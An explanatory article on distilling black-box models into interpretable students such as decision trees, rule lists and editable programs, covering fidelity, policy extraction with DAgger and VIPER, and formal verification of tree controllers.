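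Frosst and Hinton used a different kind of student, a soft decision tree. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right instead of left. The prediction comes from the leaf with the highest probability. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train all the nodes together, using targets that combine the true labels with the network's predictions.

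They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network was 99.21% accurate. A soft tree with eight levels reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when distilled from the network, so distillation closed about half the gap between the directly trained tree and the network. Distillation helped much less on a dataset of capital letters described by numerical attributes. It raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks it was distilled from scored 95.9%.

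These trees are also harder to read than ordinary ones. On MNIST, each question assigns a weight to every pixel, and Frosst and Hinton display these weights as an image. The image for a node that separates 3s from 8s highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a medical table, the equivalent question would be a weighted sum of every measurement in the record, and the reader would have no image to help interpret it.

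Results with tabular foundation models as teachers are mixed. *MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) compared CART trees trained directly with CART trees distilled from TabPFN, using 64 datasets and trees of at most five levels. With up to 200 training cases, the distilled trees did slightly worse on yes/no tasks, with an average AUC of 0.659 against 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.748 against 0.759 on the other. With up to 1,000 cases, they had the best average rank of all the methods tested. This is surprising, since a teacher ought to help most when data are scarce. However, the same teacher did help a tree trained by gradient descent at 200 cases, raising its average AUC on the same tasks from 0.635 to 0.655 and from 0.725 to 0.752. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how the student is trained as well as on the teacher.

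Some students keep nearly all of the teacher's performance but are no easier to read. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), students built with LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the teacher's AUC. If the teacher's AUC is 0.85, that is a loss of at most about 0.01. Such a student may take less compute to run, but it is still a black box. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) estimates that describing 500 boosted trees with six levels each would take 32,000 rules.

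Other methods start from boosted trees and extract a shorter list of rules. *RCProb* (2026) tested one on 23 datasets using macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes. The boosted trees scored 0.859 and the rules 0.829, and the rules' fidelity to the trees was 0.910. The rules also gave much better probability estimates than a single decision tree.

A teacher can also guide the student's structure without supplying its labels. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to find groups of two or three inputs that act together. They added terms for those groups to an EBM, the GAM built from small trees, and compared it with five other models on a collection of small regression datasets. By absolute error, the EBM had an average rank of 2.26, between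 TabPFN at 1.63 and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, at 3.30. Ranks don't show how much larger the EBM's error was than TabPFN's. A term with three inputs is harder to read than a curve or a heat map, but it can capture some patterns that a GAM with only pair terms would miss.

### Deploying the student

If the student replaces the teacher, it should be judged on its own accuracy, which high fidelity doesn't guarantee. Suppose a yes/no teacher is right in 92% of cases and the student agrees with it in 95%. In the other 5%, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. The student's accuracy is 87% if the teacher is right in all of those cases and 97% if the student is. The higher figure is possible because the teacher is wrong in 8% of cases, which could include every case where they disagree.

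With a for the teacher's accuracy and f for the fidelity, the limits are

a − (1 − f) ≤ student's accuracy ≤ a + (1 − f)

If the models disagree more often than the teacher is wrong, the upper limit becomes 1 + f − a, because some disagreements must fall on cases the teacher got right. With three or more classes, the student can also be wrong when it disagrees with a wrong teacher.

If the disagreements fell at random, the student would be right in 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 8% = 87.8% of cases, close to the lower limit. The TREPAN results are better than random disagreement would produce. On heart disease, the tree and the network disagreed in 5.9% of cases, and the tree was 2.7 points less accurate. The disagreements must therefore consist of 4.3% of all cases where the network was right and 1.6% where the tree was right. So about 27% of the disagreements fell on the network's errors, although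 the network was wrong in only 15.5% of all cases. On the promoter task, the tree corrected more than half of the network's errors but added even more new ones.

These limits are useful when a supplier reports only fidelity, or when the outcomes won't be known for years. A hospital with recorded outcomes doesn't need them, because it can measure the student's accuracy directly.

### Using the student to explain the teacher

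The other option is to keep using the teacher and treat the student as a post-hoc explanation. The student's accuracy then matters much less than its fidelity to the teacher. Bastani, Kim and Bastani distilled a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. The forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 on real outcomes, so a perfectly faithful tree would have predicted diabetes just as badly, but it would still have been useful for finding out what was wrong with the forest.

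When the tree disagrees with the forest, however, its explanation of the forest's output is false. If the forest rates a patient as high risk and the tree's path ends in "low risk", that path can't be the reason for the forest's rating. With 95% fidelity, the two disagree on one patient in twenty. Even when they agree, the explanation may be wrong, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

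The diabetes study shows that such a tree can still be useful. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a lower risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that reduced their risk. The researchers checked that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data. The tree gave them a specific pattern to check, and the check did not require the tree to be right about every patient.

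They also tested whether people could read the tree by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about it and about a shorter list of rules. When asked which parts of the model applied to certain patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. Because the students had training in the field, the results may not carry over to doctors or patients.

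*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to explain language models trained to classify text, for example as toxic or sarcastic. The student is a points score with sixteen yes/no variables taken from the language model's internal activity. Its fidelity averaged 88.8% across six two-class tasks, but was only 66.2% on the 281 test texts that the language models got wrong. An auditor would probably most want to understand those errors.

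The researchers then kept the same variables but refitted the points to the true labels, and fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from both models classifying the same texts correctly. The variables' names can also mislead, because each variable is named after a word, such as "amazing", that on average appeared in only about 10% of the texts where the variable was active.

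To run the score without the original language model, Gao and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the sixteen variables from the text. When they also trained it to match the language model's final answers, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the network became less accurate at predicting the variables, which are the evidence for those answers.

Craig and colleagues avoid false explanations of this kind by using the student to make every prediction and the teacher to help fit it. For each new case, they fit a separate linear model that gives more weight to training cases for which the teacher predicts a similar outcome. They also pull the model towards the teacher's prediction for the new case. On data about cars' fuel economy, the average squared error was 10.81 for a single linear model, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for the local models. Users can see exactly how each linear model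 reached its prediction, but there is no single model to inspect in advance. A hospital using this method could not rely on checking one asthma weight, because the weight could differ from patient to patient.

### What average fidelity can hide

A student can have high fidelity overall and still often disagree with the black box on a small group. Suppose a hospital tests a student on 2,000 patients, 150 of whom have asthma, and finds a fidelity of 95%. If all 100 disagreements are among the patients with asthma, fidelity in that group is only 33%. TREPAN makes this kind of failure more likely because it gives lower priority to splitting leaves that few inputs reach.

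High fidelity is also easy to achieve when one answer is rare. If the teacher rates 10% of patients as high risk, a student that rates everyone as low risk has 90% fidelity but is useless. This is why Bastani, Kim and Bastani used F1 instead of simple agreement for yes/no tasks.

One remedy is to report fidelity separately for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does with trees that explain black boxes. Users can then see when an explanation comes from an unreliable part of the tree. This doesn't catch every problem, because a tree that doesn't split on asthma will spread the asthmatics across many leaves. Builders should therefore also measure fidelity in groups chosen in advance.

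Generated inputs can cause a different problem because TREPAN picks each feature separately. This can produce impossible patients, such as a pregnant man, for whom the teacher's output means little. It can also make common combinations rare. If two symptoms each occur in 5% of patients and always occur together, about 50 of every 1,000 real patients have both, but only 2 or 3 of every 1,000 generated patients do. The student may then learn little about a combination that doctors see often. TREPAN limits the damage by also using its real training cases, but few of those reach the lower nodes.

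The risk is greatest when an organisation shares its model but not its data, so the student must learn entirely from generated inputs. *TabKD* (2026) addresses this case by generating inputs meant to cover every pairwise combination of feature ranges. This makes the student less likely to miss a real combination, but it doesn't show which combinations are common. Fidelity should be tested on real inputs, whatever inputs the builder used for training.

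Students also inherit their teachers' errors. A student distilled from the 1990s pneumonia network would probably have learned the asthma pattern, and tests on recorded outcomes would not have revealed it. When the teacher is a language model, errors can also come from outside the dataset. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) builds trees from rules that a language model generates, and warns that the trees inherit the model's biases and may be inaccurate on subjects where the model's knowledge is limited. The method is meant for tasks with few labelled examples, so there may be little data to check the rules against.

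An interpretable student makes such errors easier to find, but the fix depends on which model the hospital uses. If it uses the student, it can change the asthma weight and accept lower fidelity to the network. If it uses the network and keeps the student as an explanation, changing that weight doesn't affect patients and makes the explanation less faithful. The hospital would have to correct the network and distil a new student from it.

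## Turning a learned controller into a decision tree

Distillation also works on policies, and researchers call this policy extraction. The teacher is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns which ones earn more reward.

A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because its actions affect which inputs it gets next. A distilled classifier's mistake on one patient doesn't make the next patient harder to classify. But if a distilled driving policy steers slightly too far left, it may end up in a position the teacher was never in, so the training data may contain no examples of what to do there.

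### How small errors add up

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the student on states and actions recorded from the teacher. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that this can fail. Suppose each step of a task incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. Over T steps, the student's total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. A classifier with the same error rate would make only about Tε mistakes on T cases.

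For example, a student with 99% fidelity on the teacher's states wastes an average of about 37 steps in a 100-step task if it can never recover from a wrong action, because every later step is wasted too. Testing the student on the teacher's recordings would not reveal this problem, because they contain none of the states the student reaches after a mistake.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round, the teacher controls the system, and the builder trains a student on the resulting states and actions. In each later round, the latest student controls the system, and the teacher only supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The builder adds these examples to the dataset and trains a new student on everything collected so far. The dataset therefore includes states that follow the students' mistakes,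 along with the actions the teacher would take to recover. After the last round, the builder keeps the student that does best in validation.

Early students may reach states that later ones never do, so builders can let the teacher choose some of the actions in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues found that letting the student choose every action after the first round often works best. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods both at steering in a racing game, with a human as the teacher, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. A network is a more convenient teacher than a human because it can label any number of states on request.

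With enough rounds, DAgger finds a student for which

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error that any policy of the student's type could achieve on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the middle term in the 100-step example is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3. If a single mistake can ruin the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

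### VIPER, step by step

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some matter much more than others. In cart-pole, a wrong push does little harm when the pole is upright but can lose all the remaining reward when the pole is about to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore developed VIPER, the algorithm they used to produce their Pong tree. It gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward.

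The weights come from the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the teacher all along. VIPER works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and use the teacher as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for a fixed number of episodes and record every state it visits.
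3. Label each of these states with the teacher's action and add them to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the whole dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the reward lost by taking the worst action there.
5. Train a decision tree on this set with CART, make it the current policy and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best one.

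For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

Suppose that in one cart-pole state, pushing left leads to a total reward of 199 and pushing right to 198, so the state's weight is 1. In another state, the pole is leaning sharply and the two totals are 150 and 5, so the weight is 145. VIPER is 145 times as likely to draw the second state, so CART will tend to use its limited number of questions to choose the right action in states like that one.

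The weighting is cruder when there are more than two actions, because each state has a single weight that applies to every wrong action. In a Pong state where moving up would lose the point, staying still might be harmless, but CART penalizes both mistakes equally.

For networks that output only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of the Q-value. This measures how likely the network is to choose an action, which may differ from how much reward depends on the choice.

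### The loss and the bound

The loss behind VIPER is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the student's action in state s. It is the reward lost by taking the student's action once and then returning control to the teacher. Bastani and colleagues prove that if you average this loss over the states the student visits and multiply by T, you get exactly the difference in total reward between teacher and student. A student can therefore disagree with its teacher often and still perform well, as long as the disagreements are cheap.

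This loss is hard to minimise directly. Q-DAgger, the general algorithm from which VIPER derives, replaces it with an upper bound, which is the weight of the state multiplied by a convex penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. Convexity means that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. With high probability, and with enough rounds, Q-DAgger finds a student for which

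student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + Tε + a term that barely grows with T

Cost here means lost reward. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of T. This bound doesn't include the factor u from DAgger's, but ε now includes the weights, so a mistake that loses a lot of reward still increases ε. The bound improves on DAgger's only if the student is accurate in the states that matter most.

The bound covers Q-DAgger with a convex loss, but it doesn't cover VIPER, because the loss for decision trees is not convex and CART is a greedy heuristic. The evidence for VIPER therefore has to come from experiments.

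### A policy that nearly always agrees and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues illustrate their loss with a small artificial problem, described here for T = 30. The policy starts in the middle of a row of 19 positions and can move left, right or down. Moving down from the position eight steps left of the start earns a reward of 30. Reaching the right-hand end earns slightly less, say 29.5, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. The teacher moves left eight times, then down, and collects 30.

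A student that always moves left disagrees with the teacher on only one of its ten moves, when it should have moved down, and earns nothing. If the idle steps after the end are included, it disagrees on one step in 30. A student that always moves right disagrees on nine of its ten moves and earns 29.5.

The loss ℓ correctly ranks the student that always moves right above the one that always moves left, whereas counting disagreements with the teacher reverses the order. The left-moving student disagrees at only one state, but it loses 30 there. The right-moving student disagrees nine times. The first eight disagreements add nothing to its loss, because the teacher could still turn round and collect the 30 in time, and the ninth adds 0.5.

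However, VIPER's weights don't solve this problem as Bastani and colleagues define it. An impossible move, such as moving down from the starting position, ends the episode with no reward. This means the worst action reduces the total reward by 30 in almost every position, so the weights are almost all equal and the left-moving student still looks better. Leaving out the impossible moves fixes this. The weight is then 30 where the teacher moves down, 0.5 just before the right-hand end, and 0 everywhere else. The example is therefore a good argument for the exact loss, but a weaker one for VIPER's approximation of it.

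### Tree size and reward in Pong

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Pong, using trees of 4 to 16 levels. These were the smallest trees that reached each score:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree with a perfect score of 21 is about a tenth the size of DAgger's. But it is six times larger than VIPER's tree with a score of 20, so somebody who wanted to read the tree might prefer to lose one point per game.

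However, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that DAgger and Q-DAgger trees of the same size performed about equally well on Pong. They suggest several possible reasons. Their teacher had no Q-function, so they had to use log-probabilities. Their trees could also test the difference between two variables, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The tenfold advantage may therefore depend on the teacher and the type of tree, so it is probably worth trying both algorithms.

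Training a tree to copy a network seems to work better than training it from scratch by reinforcement learning, at least with older methods. Bastani and colleagues tried one such method on cart-pole, and it reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER's trees reached 200.

### Half-cheetah and the choice of teacher

Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running forward. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

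Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report a much larger loss on the same task. They distilled networks for ten tasks into trees, nine of which appear here (higher scores are better, including among the negative ones):

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
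| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (a two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree scored 44% lower than the network. One reason is probably the tree's small size, as they suggest. They allowed at most 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes in total, about a fifth as many as the earlier tree had.

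The other reason is that the 2026 work had a better teacher. Its network, trained with a method called SAC, scored more than twice as much as the PPO-trained network that Bastani and colleagues used in 2018. The smaller 2026 tree scored higher than both the 2018 tree and the 2018 network, although the simulator versions may differ. If the scores are comparable, the 2018 tree was 4% behind its own teacher but 55% behind the 2026 network. Measuring the performance gap against a mediocre teacher can make a simple model look better than it is.

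The same problem explains the odd result for lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, where the tree scored 233 and its teacher network only 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that simplifying it helped, but they did not test this. The network was poor anyway, since the usual threshold for solving the task is 200. In the version with continuous actions, the teacher scored 262 and the tree was 10% worse, so the first result doesn't show that trees land spacecraft better than networks do.

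### Pruning the extracted tree

Ringer and Tokic then tried to shrink their trees. In their main method, they run the policy, count how often it reaches each node, and remove the least visited nodes. They then run the smaller tree and restore the nodes if the reward has fallen too far. This check is needed because a rarely visited node may still be crucial, such as one that handles a pole about to fall.

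On cart-pole, the tree could be cut to six leaves without losing performance. On most tasks, the reward fell slowly as leaves were removed, then sharply beyond a certain point. The results were less regular for lunar lander with continuous actions, where the tree scored 236 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 and 206 with 32. Scores on this task have a standard deviation of roughly 90 to 160 across episodes, so some of these differences may be luck. Anyone who picks the best-scoring tree from a long series should test it again on new episodes.

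### Policies as editable programs

A tree is easy to rewrite as a program of if-else statements, which people can then edit. INTERPRETER, a system by Kohler and colleagues, does this automatically and produces Python code. Its trees can compare two variables directly, as in "is the paddle higher than the ball?". An ordinary tree can only compare one variable at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many questions to locate the paddle and then check the ball against that position. On the Atari games, none of the ordinary trees they tested came close to the networks. Programs with 64 nodes that compared variables directly matched or beat the networks on six of eight games.

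Kohler and colleagues edited some of these programs by hand. One of their Pong programs checks the opponent's vertical position, which is 99.9% correlated with the ball's during normal play. Like the asthma pattern, this correlation holds in the training data but may not hold later. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, policies that rely on the opponent's position do much worse. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in the program. Without retraining, the edited program did as well as the original in the normal game and kept its performance in the modified one.

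In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward comes mostly from shooting enemies. The network and the program extracted from it both ignored the rescues. Kohler and colleagues added one rule that sends the submarine upwards when a diver's position meets a certain condition, and the share of games with at least one rescued diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The program had copied the network well, and the fault was in the reward used to train the network.

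They also improved performance by editing the programs. In Tennis, programs with up to 64 nodes could not match the network, so they extracted a 32-node program for each side of the net and added a question to choose between them. The combined program did better than a single 64-node program, probably because CART's greedy search had not found this division.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the program will be easier to read than the original. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human rule for fertilising maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, into a program. The program reproduced the rule's actions perfectly, but it used tests such as whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, which a farmer would find harder to follow than the three dates.

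Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, and INTERPRETER's programs got the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. However, the researchers told participants in the questionnaire that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and asked for their opinions without testing their understanding. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the study of the diabetes tree, in which participants had to answer questions about the model.

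### Which tasks lose little and which lose much

The largest comparison so far is *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025). They distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including linear formulas, trees and very small networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, about 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games, so the Atari results are the least certain.

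The simple policies almost always matched the networks on classic control tasks. On robot tasks and Atari games, even the best distillation method fell short of the networks on average. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control and robot tasks, as the theory about accumulating errors predicts. Q-DAgger did best on Atari games. The teachers here had proper Q-functions, which is consistent with the idea that the lack of one affected the earlier Pong results.

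The number of variables seems to matter a great deal. Some compact policies solved Pong, which has 20 variables in this version, and half-cheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. However, the threshold for solving a task can be low. For half-cheetah it was 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network scored, so a tree can solve the task and still be far behind the best network.

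Half-cheetah is also the task on which the studies disagree most. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues reported that their programs matched a SAC network on half-cheetah but failed on two other robots, Walker and Hopper. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 44% lower than a SAC network on half-cheetah, even though it was allowed far more leaves. The ability to compare two variables may explain some of the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Both studies found a large loss on Walker.

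One likely reason robots are difficult is that a standard tree gives the same action for every state that reaches a leaf. Cart-pole needs only a push left or right. Walker needs six continuous motor commands at every step, and a tree can only approximate smooth changes in them with many small jumps. This can't be the whole explanation, because Swimmer also has continuous commands and the tree matched the network there. Swimmer may be easier because it has only two commands and can't fall over.

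Kohler and colleagues found that no single type of simple policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best compromise between reward and interpretability on Pong, while a very small network was best on lunar lander. They measured interpretability by rewriting each policy as plain Python and recording the program's size and how long it took to choose an action. These measures are practical for thousands of policies, but they reflect how much there is to read and compute. People may still find a short network harder to understand than a longer tree.

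### Optimal trees for small problems

Part of the loss comes from imitation itself. A student too small to reproduce the teacher's strategy might do better with a different strategy. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore search directly for the tree with the highest reward, without a teacher. Their method, OMDT, gives a solver the following problem:

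maximise the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) measures how often the policy does so, counting later steps slightly less. The frequencies must be consistent with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Further constraints require that each question in the tree use one variable and one threshold, that each leaf give one action, and that x(s, a) be zero unless the tree chooses a in s. The solver gradually finds better trees and can eventually prove that no better tree of that size exists.

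Vos and Verwer tested trees with three levels of questions, or seven questions in all, on 13 small problems. On eight of them, the trees performed nearly as well as the best possible policy of any kind. On seven problems, the solver proved within two hours that it had found the best tree of that size. In a navigation problem, a seven-question tree did as well as a 68-question tree that copied the optimal policy exactly.

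Imitation failed most clearly on a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 1, OMDT's tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19. VIPER used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions on the right side of the grid, which the teacher often crosses but VIPER's small tree never reached. It then had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

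VIPER's weights can't correct this, because Q(s, a) measures the expected return if the teacher takes over after action a. A narrow path between two holes may be the best route for a teacher that can follow it precisely, but a bad one for a seven-question tree. DAgger's guarantee doesn't help either, since it ensures a good student only if some policy of the student's type can imitate the teacher well.

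Imitation doesn't cause all of VIPER's losses, though. On a problem built around the "exactly one of two" rule, VIPER scored 0.34 and OMDT scored 1.00. A likely cause is that VIPER builds its trees with CART, which is greedy. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER did better than OMDT, 0.80 to 0.43, because OMDT's solver ran out of time on the game's 2,424 states.

OMDT also needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. OMDT therefore can't be used for a robot like half-cheetah, whose state is 17 continuous numbers. It suits problems such as deciding how much stock to order or when to switch a traffic light, if they can be described with a few hundred states.

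### Several trees that have to cooperate

Replacing several networks at once creates another difficulty, because a tree that learns to work alongside expert networks may fail when its partners are also trees. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, compared two ways of extending VIPER to several agents. IVIPER trains each tree separately, as if all the other agents were still networks. MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time. When choosing a question for one tree, it predicts what the other trees would do once finished, and it discards training examples in which too few of them would act correctly.

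IVIPER and MAVIPER were tested on three simulated games with trees of at most six levels. When a single tree replaced one network, the team kept at least 75% of its performance in most cases. MAVIPER outperformed IVIPER mainly when whole teams switched to trees. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which is the real one. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time and MAVIPER's succeeded 77% of the time.

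The trees' structure suggests why. MAVIPER's two defenders usually based their decisions on different targets, so between them they covered both. IVIPER's defenders both based their decisions mostly on the real target, which left the other one uncovered and made it easier for the opponent to guess correctly. Testing each tree separately would have missed most of this difference.

### What symbolic inputs hide

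The trees that play Atari games use symbolic inputs, such as the positions and speeds of objects, instead of the pixels on the screen. Kohler and colleagues take these inputs from the game's memory. Symbolic inputs make the tree's questions readable, since a person can interpret "is the ball above the paddle?" but not a question about the brightness of one pixel.

The conversion can leave out information that the policy needs. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the inputs for Seaquest omit the oxygen level, no policy can learn to surface in time. In Ms. Pac-Man, some conversion methods treat the walls as background, although a player must know where the walls are to get through the maze. Reading the tree might not reveal either problem, because missing inputs don't appear in it.

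A tree may also be unable to copy its teacher because its inputs leave out information the teacher uses. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network works from images, while the tree uses symbolic inputs. If the network reacts to something those inputs omit, it will choose different actions in situations where the tree's inputs are identical, and no tree of any size can reproduce both. Part of a performance gap may therefore come from the choice of inputs. Builders can check this by training a network on the same symbolic inputs as the tree.

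Outside a game, a controller usually can't read exact positions from memory. A robot might need a second neural network to find objects in its camera images and pass their positions to the tree. The tree would still be readable, but the system would include a black box, and a mistake in locating an object could lead to a bad action even if every question in the tree were sensible. Bastani and colleagues consider symbolic inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, since most proofs about a controller need a symbolic model of the system anyway.

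## Proving properties of the simpler controller

A decision tree can match its teacher in every test game and still lose an untested one. If a controller fails from 1% of its possible starting states, it will still pass all 50 of 50 randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that neural policies can behave unsafely under rare conditions, and that tests alone can't rule this out. A proof can rule it out, and proofs are often practical for small trees.

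### What a proof needs

To prove that a controller is safe, an engineer needs a property, a model of the system's dynamics and a set of starting states. The property has to be precise, such as "the pole never leans more than 12 degrees". The dynamics are a function f that gives the next state from the current state s and the action π(s) that the policy chooses there:

next state = f(s, π(s))

The controller is safe for n steps if every run from every starting state stays within the safe states up to step n. Other properties require the controller to reach a goal, such as getting a car to the top of a hill within 200 steps.

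### How a tree becomes a set of constraints

Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one variable with a threshold, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, give a cart-pole tree with three leaves. If θ is the pole's angle in radians, with negative values to the left, and ω is its angular velocity, the tree works like this:

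- If θ ≤ −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

The action is the same everywhere in a box. If the dynamics are linear, the next state is therefore a linear function of the current state within each box, and each leaf gives one if-then statement: if the state is in this box, the next state follows from this formula. Piecewise-linear dynamics, such as a ball bouncing off a wall, only require cutting the boxes into smaller pieces. All the statements must hold at every step. (The formula printed by Bastani and colleagues joins them with "or", which any sequence of states would satisfy. It should be "and".)

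The engineer gives these constraints to a solver, along with the set of starting states and the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these, the values describe a counterexample, which is a run in which the controller violates the property. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property.

### A losing start in toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they couldn't prove that their Pong tree never loses. They built a toy version of the game instead. A ball bounces without friction on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

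"Never loses" covers unlimited time, but the solver can check only a limited number of steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1, and set out to prove that it always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The same argument applies again after each return, so a proof for 40 steps covers the whole game.

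VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that averaged a perfect score over 50 games. The solver still found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

The researchers examined this counterexample and found two repairs. The first adds a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had been choosing a clearly bad one. The second keeps the tree unchanged and makes the paddle 9 units long. Because a change that removes one failure can introduce another, they ran the solver again for each repair, and it proved in under 5 seconds that the controller never loses.

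Lengthening the paddle changes the machine instead of the controller, and engineers may sometimes find that cheaper or more reliable.

### Ten steps of cart-pole, and two hundred

Bastani and colleagues also proved a safety property for a version of cart-pole in which the cart moves right while keeping the pole up. For a three-node tree, the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up when all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. However, the proof covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step task, and it uses a linear approximation of the dynamics that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

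Later work showed that a tree can pass a ten-step check and still fail afterwards. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 new trees for the standard balancing task and tried to verify them for 200 steps. None passed, and simulations found real failures for 20 of them. Three of the trees had nearly perfect average rewards, and all three passed a ten-step check. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of finding a failure.

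The 2018 trees may still be safe, because these are different trees on a slightly different task. But a nearly perfect score and a ten-step proof are not enough to show that a tree will keep the pole up for a whole episode.

### Following a set of states through time

König and colleagues used reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once. Suppose θ and ω both start between −0.05 and 0.05. The three-leaf tree above cuts this box in two at its θ = −0.014 threshold, pushing left in one piece and right in the other. The verifier moves each piece forward one step, encloses the result in a new box and checks whether that box extends outside the safe region. It then cuts the new boxes at the tree's thresholds and repeats.

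The enclosing boxes are slightly larger than the true sets of states, so a "safe" result is a proof but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. König and colleagues found that the typical excess per step was at most 0.02% of the box's width. The excess builds up over time because a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action. The simulated failures are therefore needed to show that 20 of the 21 trees really are unsafe.

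The number of pieces can also grow quickly, up to ℓᵏ after k steps for a tree with ℓ leaves. In practice, Schilling and colleagues found that the tree's size mattered less than how often the sets of states crossed a threshold. Trees can be harder to verify than networks because they can switch abruptly from a push left to a push right between similar states, where a network would usually choose similar actions.

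A step-by-step check would miss a drone that leaves its safe corridor and returns between two steps. Schilling and colleagues therefore used a method that also encloses all the states the system passes through between steps. They applied it to a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, controlled by a 177-node tree copied from a neural network, and proved that the drone stays in its corridor and reaches the goal.

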